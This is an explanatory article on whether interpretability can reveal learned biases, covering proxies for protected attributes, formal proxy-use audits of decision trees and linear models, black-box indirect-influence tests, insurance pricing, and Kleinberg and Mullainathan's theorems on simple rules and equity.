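# Interpretability as a fairness tool: can inspecting a model reveal the biases it has learned?

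## What would it mean for a model to encode a protected attribute?

Interpretability research tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. A model is a procedure that a computer works out from past cases. It takes in facts about a new case, called features, and returns an output such as a credit score or a diagnosis. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use models to make or support decisions about people. Past cases often reflect discrimination, so a model can acquire a bias that nobody wrote into it. Since at least 2017, researchers have suggested that looking inside a model could reveal such biases.

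### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or ethics restricts decisions. The lists differ by place and purpose. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* names nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. In American lending, the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* covers race or colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, according to a summary by the FDIC, a federal bank regulator. It also covers income from public assistance, which the British list does not include.

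A proxy is a feature, or a quantity computed from features, that is strongly associated with a protected attribute. A first name on a CV can reveal gender by itself, and a browsing history can reveal it even though no single page visit would (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025). Proxies that combine features are harder to find by checking features one at a time, which is roughly what lenders do. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, cites earlier research in which institutions kept green, yellow and red lists of variables, but regulators gave no firm numerical guidance on where to draw the line between colours.

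A check of this kind can miss even a single feature that reveals group membership. Sharma imagines a yes/no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for only some of the people in it. The association between the feature and the group may look weak when averaged over the whole population. But everyone with a "yes" belongs to the group, and a sufficiently flexible model can treat those people differently.

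### Why deleting the attribute fails

Computer scientists call leaving race or sex out of the data "fairness through blindness," or "fairness through unawareness." This obvious remedy has a flaw that a small example can show.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In the north of the city live 400 of the applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the rest live in the south. The bank does not record anyone's group. It approves every applicant from the north and refuses every applicant from the south. Because region stands in for group, the bank approves 80% of group A (400 of 500) and 20% of group B (100 of 500). Guessing "A" for every northerner and "B" for every southerner would be correct for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with about 500 for coin tosses.

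In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used the term "redundant encoding" for cases where other data already contain a protected attribute, so deleting the attribute's own column removes little information about it. They were concerned with companies that base decisions on months or years of online activity, where group membership may be spread across the whole record without the company or the user knowing. They cited an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own answer from his profile would not have hidden it.

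Nobody has to intend any of this, because ordinary training produces it. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, work through a case in which loan clerks have set interest rates by the formula

rate = base − salary − race,

where "salary" and "race" are scores. Put the bank's two groups into it, with +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and a member of B pays two points more than a member of A on the same salary. A linear model trained on these rates, with race included, simply recovers the clerks' formula. It gives region no weight, since region adds nothing once race is known.

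Now delete race and train again. If salary has no correlation with race or region, the best-fitting formula becomes

rate = base − salary − *r* × region,

where region is +1 for the north and −1 for the south, and *r* is the correlation between region and race. In the bank's city the two scores agree for 800 applicants and disagree for 200, so *r* = (800 − 200)/1,000 = 0.6. Southerners now pay 0.6 points above the neutral rate and northerners 0.6 below it. The average member of B still pays 0.72 points more than the average member of A. Deletion has cut the gap from 2 points to 0.72, which is a real reduction, but 36% of the clerks' discrimination survives under another name (the surviving share is *r* squared). The 100 southerners in group A now pay a penalty that the clerks never meant for them. And if the bank adds more features that together predict race better than region does, the surviving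 share climbs back towards 100%.

Deleting the proxies as well would remove useful information, because facts relevant to a decision are often proxies too. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) takes this point from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. The length of a person's credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also indicates their age. If a lender removed all such facts, its model would predict repayment less accurately for everybody.

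### Measuring the difference between groups

One can also ignore the inputs and compare outcomes across groups. Three measures are common in arguments about bias. The share flagged is the proportion of a group that the model marks for the unwelcome outcome, here refusal. The false positive rate is the proportion flagged among people who should not be flagged. The false discovery rate is the proportion of flagged people who should not have been flagged.

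The last two sound alike and can disagree completely. Suppose that 100 people in each group would default on a loan, and that defaulters are as common in the north as in the south. The bank's rule then gives these figures:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 400 (20%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| False discovery rate | 80 of 100 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

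A reliable payer in group B is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group A. Yet the false discovery rates are identical, so a bank that published only those rates could report no difference between the groups.

Equal results on a group measure do not prove that a model is fair either. Dwork and colleagues show that statistical parity, which holds when the model treats the same share of each group favourably, can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals. For example, a seller could satisfy parity by choosing the wrong members of a disadvantaged group, which would give the whole group a bad track record.

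To calculate these figures, an auditor needs only black-box access, which is the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, and data on who belongs to which group. The error rates also require data on who would have repaid. White-box access is the ability to examine the model's internals. For a neural network, these include its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside auditors of the leading AI companies often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that white-box access allows far more scrutiny.

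Access to a model's internals may add little, however, when measuring a gap between groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps in their average predictions for two groups, then had simulated auditors estimate each gap with different resources. The number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model mattered more than access to the classifier's inner layers. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the result may not carry over to large systems, but it makes sense because auditors can estimate a gap in outputs from the outputs alone. Inspection is more likely to help explain how the gap arises.

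### Encoded, used, wrong

People who report that a model "has learned race" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a model encodes race may mean that someone could predict a person's race from the model's internal values, called activations. To test this, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations and checks its predictions on new cases. Accurate predictions show only that the information is present.

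People who say a model encodes race may mean that the model uses race, so that changing race, or the model's internal stand-in for it, changes the output. Evidence for this claim has to come from an intervention. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes use by a model from association in a population. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes an association in the population, while the claim that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race describes what the model does.

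*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) bases its formal definition of proxy use on the distinction between using a protected attribute and having data that could reveal it. The paper gives the example of a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. The bank uses race explicitly if it approves applicants by race, and by inference if it approves only those from the two mostly white zip codes. If it instead approves one mostly white zip code and one mostly Black one, perhaps because both are suburban, zip code decides every application and the bank could still infer race from its data. But living in an approved zip code is not associated with race, so Datta and colleagues do not count this as using race. Under a definition that did, most machine-learned models would count as using protected attributes, since almost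 any protected attribute can be predicted from enough features.

Neural networks can likewise hold information that they don't use. The last layer of a typical network takes features from earlier layers, gives each a weight and adds them up. A network might, for example, classify coloured shapes by colour using two features, where colour depends on their sum and shape on their difference. A probe could read shape perfectly from those features, even though the network uses only their sum to predict colour. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue that finding race in a network's features is not enough to show that its diagnoses rely on race.

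Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used about 230,000 chest X-rays to compare how well a model encodes an attribute with how much its diagnoses depend on it. They scored both probes and diagnoses by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Probes recovered the patient's sex at 0.942. When the researchers subtracted the signal for sex and retrained the final classifier, its score for detecting medical findings fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing its signal lowered the score by 0.018. They subtracted only the part of the signal that a linear formula could detect, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what was left. The finding therefore covers only linear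 use, and other kinds of use may have remained.

Finally, people may mean that the model's use of race is wrong. Measurements of the model can't establish this on their own, because it is a judgment about reasons and effects. Suppose the loans in the earlier example are mortgages and the south of the city floods. The flooding gives the bank a reason for its rule. If a manager had instead picked the north because group A lives there, the bank would lack that reason, but the rule and the approval rates would be the same. In Datta and colleagues' method, software finds candidate uses of a proxy and a human judge decides which are acceptable. The law makes its own distinction between direct discrimination (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) and indirect discrimination (a neutral rule that unjustifiably disadvantages a group).

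### The hope, and two ways to pursue it

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made an early and much-quoted case for inspection in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand, and argued that it can help people judge whether a system is fair, because fairness is hard to specify in full. A bank that wants a fair loan classifier may explicitly protect some groups and still overlook a bias it had not thought of. Output tests cover only the comparisons somebody thought to make, whereas a person who can read the model's procedure might notice something unexpected.

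That claim is more modest than the one the paper is sometimes cited for. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote of "qualitatively ascertaining" fairness, and they acknowledged that fairness researchers had made rigorous progress using formal criteria without interpretability. People have continued to link interpretability with fairness anyway. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also address fairness. It also records critics' complaint that many explanation methods are poorly suited to detecting bias.

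There are two ways to get something readable. One is to build an interpretable model, whose full decision procedure a person can read, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a points score. Rudin, the best-known advocate of this approach, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that bias can be much easier to detect and debate in such a model, often with negligible loss of accuracy. Her main example is a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes. It predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in American courts that draws on more than 130 factors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), accept that simple models may be easier to audit but argue that simplifying a model can itself harm disadvantaged groups. A reader can also understand a rule completely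 and still miss a proxy in it. Anyone can follow "Approve if the applicant lives in the north", but a reader who does not know who lives where cannot tell from the rule that location is a proxy for a protected attribute.

The other way is to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's predictions produced by a separate method after training. The reader then has to trust the account as well as the model. Rudin points out that an explanation can match a model's predictions fairly well while relying on different features. In the bank example, "approve group A, refuse group B" agrees with the bank's actual rule on 800 of the 1,000 applications, but it uses an attribute that the actual rule does not take as an input. An explanation could also leave out a proxy that the model does rely on, which would be worse for anyone looking for bias. *Fairness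 of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, takes the view that post hoc methods with only black-box access cannot reliably certify the fairness of the model they approximate.

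## How can a hidden proxy be found in a model whose workings can be read?

A decision tree or a points score is a short computer program, so software can take it apart and test the pieces. In 2017 Datta and colleagues used this approach to search for proxies in decision trees, rule lists, linear models (which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results) and random forests (collections of trees that vote). They define proxy use as a step inside the model that is closely associated with a protected attribute and that changes the output. Their method measures how strong the association is and how much the step affects the output.

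### Taking the model apart

The software starts by splitting the program into two parts. One is an intermediate computation, such as the test "Does the applicant live in the north?" The other is the rest of the program, with a blank where that computation was. Even a small tree can be split in many ways, because the suspect part can be a single test, a whole branch or the entire tree.

For each cut, the software first measures the association between the suspect part's result, X, and the protected attribute, Z:

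d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The value of d is 1 if X and Z each completely determine the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

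Scores on this scale run lower than one might expect. At the bank that approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south, region correctly predicts the group of 800 out of 1,000 applicants. Knowing an applicant's region still leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the group, and knowing the group leaves the same amount about the region, for a total of 1.44 bits. Region and group together have 1.72 bits of uncertainty, so d = 1 − 1.44/1.72, or about 0.16.

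The second number is influence, the probability that an applicant's decision changes when the suspect part's result for that applicant is replaced with its result for another. Both applicants are chosen at random, and everything else stays the same. At this bank, the replacement changes the region half the time, and every change of region flips the decision, so the region test has an influence of 0.5.

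The auditor sets a threshold for each number, and the software reports the location of every part of the program that reaches both thresholds. Datta and colleagues show that this search finds every part that meets their definition and no others, though they add that the definition does not cover all indirect discrimination.

If the human judge rejects the use of a proxy, the software repairs the model by replacing a computation with a constant, for instance by treating everyone as a northerner. It tries replacements in and around the rejected part and keeps those that bring either association or influence down to its threshold. It then chooses the one that reduces accuracy least. Each repair makes the model smaller, so the process must eventually end.

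### Why association must run in both directions

An auditor worried about race mainly wants to know whether X reveals race, and H(Z|X) alone measures that. The formula also includes H(X|Z) because a detailed record reveals race almost regardless of how the model uses it.

In the earlier example, a bank serves four zip codes, two white and two Black. Assume that all four are equally common and each is home to one race only. The full zip code reveals race exactly, so a one-way measure would give it the top score even if the bank approved one white and one Black zip code. The two-way measure gives it 0.5, because someone who knows an applicant's race still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the zip code, out of 2 bits for the pair. With 1,024 zip codes, the score would fall to 0.1. But the test "Is this one of the white zip codes?" discards everything except race and scores 1, while the even-handed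 bank's test, "Is this one of the two suburban zip codes?", scores 0.

The measure therefore picks out the step where a program narrows its information down to race. Datta and colleagues give the example of a zip code where only the final digit is a proxy. Their method would flag a computation that extracts that digit, but it would not flag the zip code as a whole. The drawback is that a step that mixes race with much other information gets a low score, even if race is the part that matters to the decision.

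### A masked proxy

The method can also catch a proxy that leaves overall approval rates equal. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to lend to white applicants and to hide the fact. It knows each applicant's zip code and whether the applicant has shown high or low interest in a loan, and it decides as follows:

| | High interest | Low interest |
|---|---|---|
| White zip codes | Approve | Refuse |
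| Black zip codes | Refuse | Approve |

The bank approves the Black applicants who are least likely to take up the offer. Suppose that the two races apply in equal numbers, zip code reveals race exactly, and half of each group is interested in the offer. The bank then approves half of each group, so race has zero association with the outcome, and comparing approval rates would not reveal the problem.

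Reading the program reveals the scheme. The test "Is this a white zip code?" has an association of 1 with race. Its influence is 0.5, because a randomly chosen second applicant is of the other race half the time, and swapping in that applicant's test result then always reverses the decision.

An outside auditor could catch this bank too, because among applicants with high interest, it approves every white applicant and no Black applicants. Someone who can read the tree knows to hold interest fixed, but the auditor would have to think of it, and a real model may have dozens of features to hold fixed, alone or in combination.

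### Same decisions, different verdicts

The method examines the text of the program because Datta and colleagues found that no definition based only on inputs and outputs can do everything one would want. They list four conditions that a definition of proxy use should meet:

- If a model takes race as an input and race can change its output, the model uses race.
- Replacing an input with a formula that always gives the same value does not change the verdict.
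- Adding or removing an input that the model ignores does not change the verdict.
- If a model's inputs are all independent of race, the model does not use race.

Each condition looks harmless, but no such definition can meet all four. The proof is in a companion paper by the same team, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), and needs only a coin. Write race as 0 or 1, toss a fair coin that also gives 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when race and the coin differ. Now take a model that outputs 1 when Y and race differ:

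| Race | Coin | Y (do race and coin differ?) | Output (do Y and race differ?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model takes Y and race as inputs, and race can change its output, so by the first condition it uses race. We can add the coin as an input that the model ignores, and by the third condition this does not change whether it uses race. We then replace Y with its formula, "Do race and the coin differ?" By the second condition, the model still uses race. But the table shows that the output always equals the coin. Race no longer affects the output, so by the third condition we can remove it. The remaining model just repeats a coin toss, and by the fourth condition such a model cannot use race.

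Someone who sees only a program's inputs and outputs cannot tell whether it introduces race and then cancels it out or never uses race at all. Reading the program's text reveals the difference, but it also means that two programs can make the same decision about every applicant and still be judged differently.

Suppose the masked bank's programmer rewrites the tree to test interest first. It then approves applicants from white zip codes if interest is high and applicants from Black zip codes if interest is low. Every decision stays the same, but the single zip-code test has become two differently worded tests. Each applies to only half the applicants, so its influence is 0.25 instead of 0.5. An auditor with an influence threshold of 0.3 would catch the first version but miss the second.

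A programmer who wanted to evade the search could keep splitting tests in this way. Datta and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they assume that the model's owner wants to find the proxies and supplies accurate code and data. The method suits a bank checking its own model better than a regulator investigating a bank it distrusts.

### What the search found in real data

Datta and colleagues tried the method on Adult, a standard set of about 48,000 census records. They imagined a bank that lends to people whom a model predicts will earn more than $50,000, and they trained a decision tree on the data with gender deleted. The tree first split people by "relationship," a field whose values include "husband" and "wife." This field was strongly associated with gender and had a large influence on the decision. The software identified it without any information about what it meant, though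 a careful person might have spotted it in advance.

The repair was less intuitive, because the software left the relationship question at the top of the tree and instead replaced a question about education, further down one of the branches, with a constant. This change made the answer about relationship matter much less to the decision.

Deleting the field and training again can produce a model with a different proxy. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* describes a test of this on the same data, with marital status as the protected attribute. The team removed relationship, an obvious proxy, but the new tree contained another one, which combined being 31 or younger, sex and having limited capital losses. Its association and influence were both 0.1. Deleting those three features as well could have made the model less accurate.

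In a test with a known answer, the same paper's team inserted a perfect proxy for alcohol use at random positions in a tree that predicted students' grades. The software found the proxy every time, as the theory guarantees. The repaired trees' agreement with the originals fell roughly linearly as the proxy's influence rose, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions.

The evidence from smaller datasets is thinner. One of these datasets came from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, had declined to promote anyone after an exam because too few minority candidates qualified. Some candidates sued and won. Datta and colleagues wrote the promotion rule as a tree with one branch for lieutenants and one for captains, and applied it to the 118 firefighters in the court's data. The association between race and the outcome was 0.044 for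 the whole tree, but 0.051 and 0.060 for its two branches. No minority candidate qualified for lieutenant and only three did for captain (the paper has "non-minorities" here, but its argument makes sense only with "minorities").

One would expect this pattern if combining two decisions partly hid a disparity in each. But the differences are small, and with 118 people they could be due to chance. The count of who qualified is better evidence of the disparity and does not require measuring entropy.

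The third dataset described 125 applicants for consumer credit in Japan. It came with an expert's rules for granting credit, one of which rejected unemployed, unmarried women. A comment in the file calls this rule "quite discriminatory." Datta and colleagues deleted gender and trained a tree on the remaining data. The tree first split applicants by whether they were jobless. The association with gender was 0.020 for that split and 0.005 for the whole model. Both figures are far below the 0.16 for region in the example above, and a lender could defend asking about employment. The search found hardly any trace of the expert's rule in this tree, though 125 people are too few to settle whether it had survived.

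### Proxies spread across many inputs

In a tree, the parts to check are fairly easy to list. A linear model is harder to check, because any subset of its terms could be the proxy. With 90 inputs there are 2^90 subsets, or more than a billion billion billion. Some proxies also use only a fraction of a term.

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a way to search all of these at once. Write the model as

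prediction = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

where each X is an input and each β its weight. A component is what remains after multiplying each term by some number between 0 and 1. Its association is the square of its correlation with the protected attribute. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the whole prediction. One term may be influential but weakly associated with race, and another strongly associated but barely influential, while 70% of the first plus all of the second passes both thresholds.

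The search treats each term as an arrow whose length shows how much the term varies. The angle between two arrows shows how the terms correlate. Components with a strong enough association all lie inside a cone around the arrow for race, or around its opposite, and the search tries to build the longest arrow that stays inside the cone. This exact problem can be hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also give a simplified version that standard software solves quickly. The simplified version overestimates influence, so it can raise false alarms, but if it finds no proxy, there is none. In their experiments, the searches took less than a second.

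They tested it on data about 1,994 American communities. After removing the variables that measured race directly, they trained a linear model on the remaining 90 to predict violent crime. The protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white percentages of the population. The input most strongly associated with this attribute had an association of 0.73. The search found a component made from 58 inputs that had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. An auditor who checked the inputs one by one would have underestimated how well the model could track race.

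Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's predictions. This was possible because other terms cancelled most of it out. Yeom and colleagues count the component as a proxy. But it resembles the coin example, where race enters a calculation and then disappears, and it is debatable whether a model uses something that the rest of its formula largely undoes.

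Their other test produced a milder result. The Chicago police used a model called the Strategic Subject List to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues could not examine it, so they trained a linear stand-in on about 290,000 records. The stand-in explained roughly 80% of the variation in the scores. Its components whose association with race was 0.05 or more accounted for less than 1% of the variance in its predictions. This finding applies to the stand-in, and the police model could contain other proxies that account for some of the unexplained 20%.

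They also let the auditor exempt one input whose use is considered justified. The software then looks for proxies that do not depend on that input. When they exempted gang membership, every remaining proxy in the Chicago stand-in had an association with race below 0.033, so much of the proxy use came from that one input. Exempting any one input in the crime model made little difference, because other inputs could take its place.

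### Measuring indirect influence from outside

Some of this is possible without reading the model. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) first ask whether a person's sex can be predicted from the rest of the data. If so, they alter the other features as little as possible until they no longer predict sex. They then run the original model on the altered data, without retraining it, and measure how much its accuracy falls.

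For a numerical feature such as income, the alteration depends on rank. A woman at the 30th percentile among women and a man at the 30th percentile among men receive the same new income, between their two old ones. Each person keeps their rank within their group, so the feature still carries useful information, but the two groups now have the same distribution of incomes.

Adler and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in which feature B was always twice feature A. A decision tree learned to classify the items perfectly using A alone. An earlier method, which scrambles one feature at a time, showed that B had no effect, which is correct in the sense that the tree doesn't use B directly. When Adler and colleagues removed the information in B from all the other features, accuracy fell from 100% to 53%, close to guessing.

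They also trained a tree on the Adult records, this time leaving sex in the data. Scrambling the sex column changed almost none of the tree's predictions, but removing information about sex from every feature changed 13% of them. Removing information about race in the same way changed 8%. The tree made almost no direct use of either attribute, but its predictions depended on information associated with them.

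This approach would detect the scheme at the masked bank, even though average approval rates are equal. Hiding race there would mean moving half of each group to zip codes of the other race, which would reverse half of all decisions. But the method could also flag the bank that approves one white and one Black zip code. If the applicants who move are spread evenly over their new zip codes, a quarter of the decisions would change, although by Datta and colleagues' definition that bank does not use race. The method also does not show where in the model the dependence lies.

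The method can also miss proxies. Adler and colleagues alter one feature at a time, so they cannot guarantee that they have removed all information about sex. Two features may each reveal nothing about sex alone but reveal it together, as the coin and Y do for race.

### What these searches can miss

Datta and colleagues' software tests one expression at a time. Even in a readable model, it can therefore miss many differently written proxies if each has a weak influence that falls below the threshold, even when their combined effect is large. Yeom and colleagues solve this problem for linear models but not for trees. Neural networks written out as expressions would be far too long to search, so they need other methods.

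The yes/no feature that Sharma imagined, which only some members of a group have, can also go undetected. Suppose the group makes up 200 of a bank's 1,000 applicants, and the bank refuses the ten members who have the feature. The feature's association with the group is 0.03 and its influence is 0.02, so it would fall below most thresholds.

Sharma proposes a test for this situation, which looks for the value or range of a feature where group membership is most concentrated. The threshold takes account of the group's size:

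T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. With B set at 19, the test flags a feature for a group that makes up 20% of the population if at least 83% of the people with some value of that feature belong to the group. For a group that makes up 3%, the threshold drops to 37%. The ten refused applicants, all of them group members, would easily trigger the test. In the Adult data, "born in the United States" scored as more informative about Asian or Pacific Islander race than "born in China," "born in India" or "born in Vietnam" on a standard average measure. Sharma's test flagged the last three. But it examines one feature at a time and does not show whether the model uses that feature.

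As an alternative to deleting a proxy, Sharma proposes adding a correction to it, calculated from the other features. In census data from California, very low education was a proxy for belonging to the category "some other race." One version of the correction cut the highest concentration of that group from 29% to 16%, close to its 12% share of the population, and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added. But to cancel differences between groups, the correction has to track group membership to some extent, so a search of the kind Datta and colleagues designed might report the correction itself as a proxy.

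A search that tests hundreds of parts of a model will find some that look associated with race by chance, especially in small datasets. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* suggests repeating the search on different portions of the data and keeping only the findings that recur. It also describes a test that shuffles the data to see how often chance alone would produce an association that strong. The paper notes that this test can show that an association is probably not zero, but not that it exceeds the auditor's threshold.

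All of these methods also require data on who belongs to which group, and companies often do not record it. Lenders commonly estimate race from surnames and addresses. Sharma points out that such estimates mix the groups together and make a real proxy look weaker than it is, so the auditor should lower the threshold.

### Extensions in insurance pricing

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address the same problem in insurance, where regulators have begun to require tests for proxies. New York's financial regulator expects insurers to show that the characteristics they use are not proxies for protected classes that could lead to unlawful discrimination. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a regression-based test and links it to the approach of Colorado's insurance regulator. The Federal Trade Commission used similar reasoning in 2007 to study whether credit-based scores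 in car insurance were proxies for race.

In Grabowicz and colleagues' example of loan clerks who set interest rates by race, adding race to the fitted formula cuts the weight on region from 0.6 to zero, which shows that region was standing in for race. This test needs only prices and customer data. But a regression that only adds up its terms would miss the proxy at the masked bank, because neither zip code nor interest affects approval when averaged over the other.

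Some researchers try to build the correction into the price. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) measures how sensitive a premium is to protected attributes, then adjusts the probabilities behind the premium until that sensitivity is zero. Missing data on race and sex are as much an obstacle here as in lending. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses insurers that have only a privacy-protected version of the attribute. Some new regulatory frameworks let insurers infer race by accepted statistical methods, but *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that inferred race can distort audit results.

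A customer may care more about one refusal or one price than about averages. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses formal logic to define a proxy for a single decision. Whether a feature is a proxy depends on the context and on background knowledge about how features constrain one another, so the same feature can be a proxy in one person's case but not in another's.

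Insurers are also starting to combine readable formulas with inputs that nobody can read. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) discusses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from an image or a piece of text. A photograph taken to assess roof damage may also show expensive cars, and the wording of a claim may reveal a customer's language background. The embedding can carry this information into the price. Removing the embedding would show how much it matters overall, but not the effect of any single attribute, because many would be removed at once.

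## Does making a model simpler make it fairer?

A short, readable model is easier to search for proxies than a long one, and a model with three features can form far fewer proxies than one with 300. In 2018 Kleinberg and Mullainathan published the main theoretical argument against concluding that short models are therefore fairer. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a simple rule can always be replaced by one that selects both better candidates and more members of a disadvantaged group. They also proved that simplifying a rule can give the decision-maker a new reason to treat that group worse.

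### Simplifying as pooling

Their model covers any decision that ranks people for a limited number of places, such as college admissions. Each applicant has a list of yes/no features and belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D. A function f gives each applicant's merit, the quality the college is looking for. Two applicants with the same features have the same merit, regardless of group.

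Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the features that go with high merit. More exactly, for any two lists of features x and x′,

if f(x) > f(x′), then A(x)/D(x) > A(x′)/D(x′)

where A(x) and D(x) are the numbers of applicants from each group with features x. Relative to A, group D becomes scarcer at every step up in merit.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells, each defined by the values of some features and open to any values of the rest. One cell might contain everyone who passed the exam, whatever their essay result. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the average merit of the people in it. The college admits cells from highest score to lowest, and draws lots within the last cell if there aren't enough places for everyone in it. Deleting a feature produces a rule of this kind. A decision tree is also one, with each endpoint as a cell.

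Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge rules by efficiency, which is the average merit of the people the college admits, and equity, which is the share of them who come from group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every possible number of places, and better on both for at least one number of places. This standard is demanding because someone who cares only about merit and someone who cares only about D's share would both have to accept the change.

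The first theorem is that any simple rule that pools people of different merit is strictly worse than some other rule. The second is that if a rule pools people of different merit and ignores group membership, splitting its cells by group increases efficiency and reduces equity.

### An exam and an essay

Suppose 200 people apply to a college that uses an exam and an essay:

| Exam | Essay | Merit | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
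|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Pass | Fail | 6 | 30 | 20 |
| Fail | Pass | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Fail | Fail | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The ratio of A to D falls from 4 in the top row to 0.25 in the bottom row, so the example meets the disadvantage condition.

Now the college drops the essay to keep things simple. The 100 people who passed the exam have an average merit of 8, and the 100 who failed have an average of 3. The college fills its 50 places by drawing lots among those who passed. It can expect an average merit of 8 and 30% of its students from group D.

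But the people who passed the exam average 8.29 in group A and only 7.33 in group D, because 40 of A's 70 also passed the essay, compared with 10 of D's 30. An applicant's group didn't help to predict merit when the college could see both results, but it does without the essay. A college that cared only about merit would now admit the people from A first, and all 50 places would go to group A, which illustrates the second theorem.

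Following the first theorem, the college could instead admit the ten people from D who passed both tests, then fill the remaining places by lot from everyone else who passed the exam. Those ten have the highest merit and all come from D, so both measures rise. With 100 places or more, the change makes no difference, because everyone who passed the exam gets in.

| Rule, with 50 places | Average merit | Share from D |
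|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 8.0 | 30% |
| Exam only, but D's ten strongest go first | 8.2 | 38% |
| Exam and group | 8.3 | 0% |
| Exam and essay | 10.0 | 20% |

The proof of the first theorem generalises this move. If a simple rule pools the two groups in one cell, that cell contains the same combinations of features for both, so some of its strongest members come from D. Moving a few of them up the ranking raises both efficiency and equity. The harder case is a rule like "exam and group," where every pooled cell contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such a rule must score someone from A above someone from D with identical features. In the example, people who passed both tests score 8.29 if they are in A and 7.33 if they are in D. Correcting this kind of error also improves both efficiency and equity.

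Group membership can even be more useful than a feature that affects merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a case with three features in which an applicant is qualified if at least two of them are "yes." Suppose each feature is "yes" for 90% of group A and 10% of group D, independently of the others. The groups are the same size, and the college has places for half the applicants. If it checks only one feature, 91% of the people it admits will be qualified, compared with 97% if it checks only group membership and admits group A.

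Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, in models where employers use race to guess what they cannot observe. In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, the college has the relevant information but discards it. Real employers sometimes discard information on purpose, for good reasons. Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* mentions "ban the box" policies, which remove the question about criminal records from job applications. If records are more common in one racial group, the second theorem suggests that an employer who can no longer ask about them has more reason to consider race.

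### How far the theorems reach

The first theorem guarantees that a better rule exists, but the most accurate model need not be that rule. In the last row of the table, the college uses both tests to pick the 50 best applicants, and 20% of them come from D, compared with 30% under the exam-only rule. Switching from the simple rule to this perfectly accurate one would therefore reduce the number of people admitted from D by a third. Kleinberg and Mullainathan discuss a similar case and suggest that it may be why simple rules seem fairer. They call this intuition misleading because other rules would improve both measures. But ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, so it has no particular tendency to find those rules.

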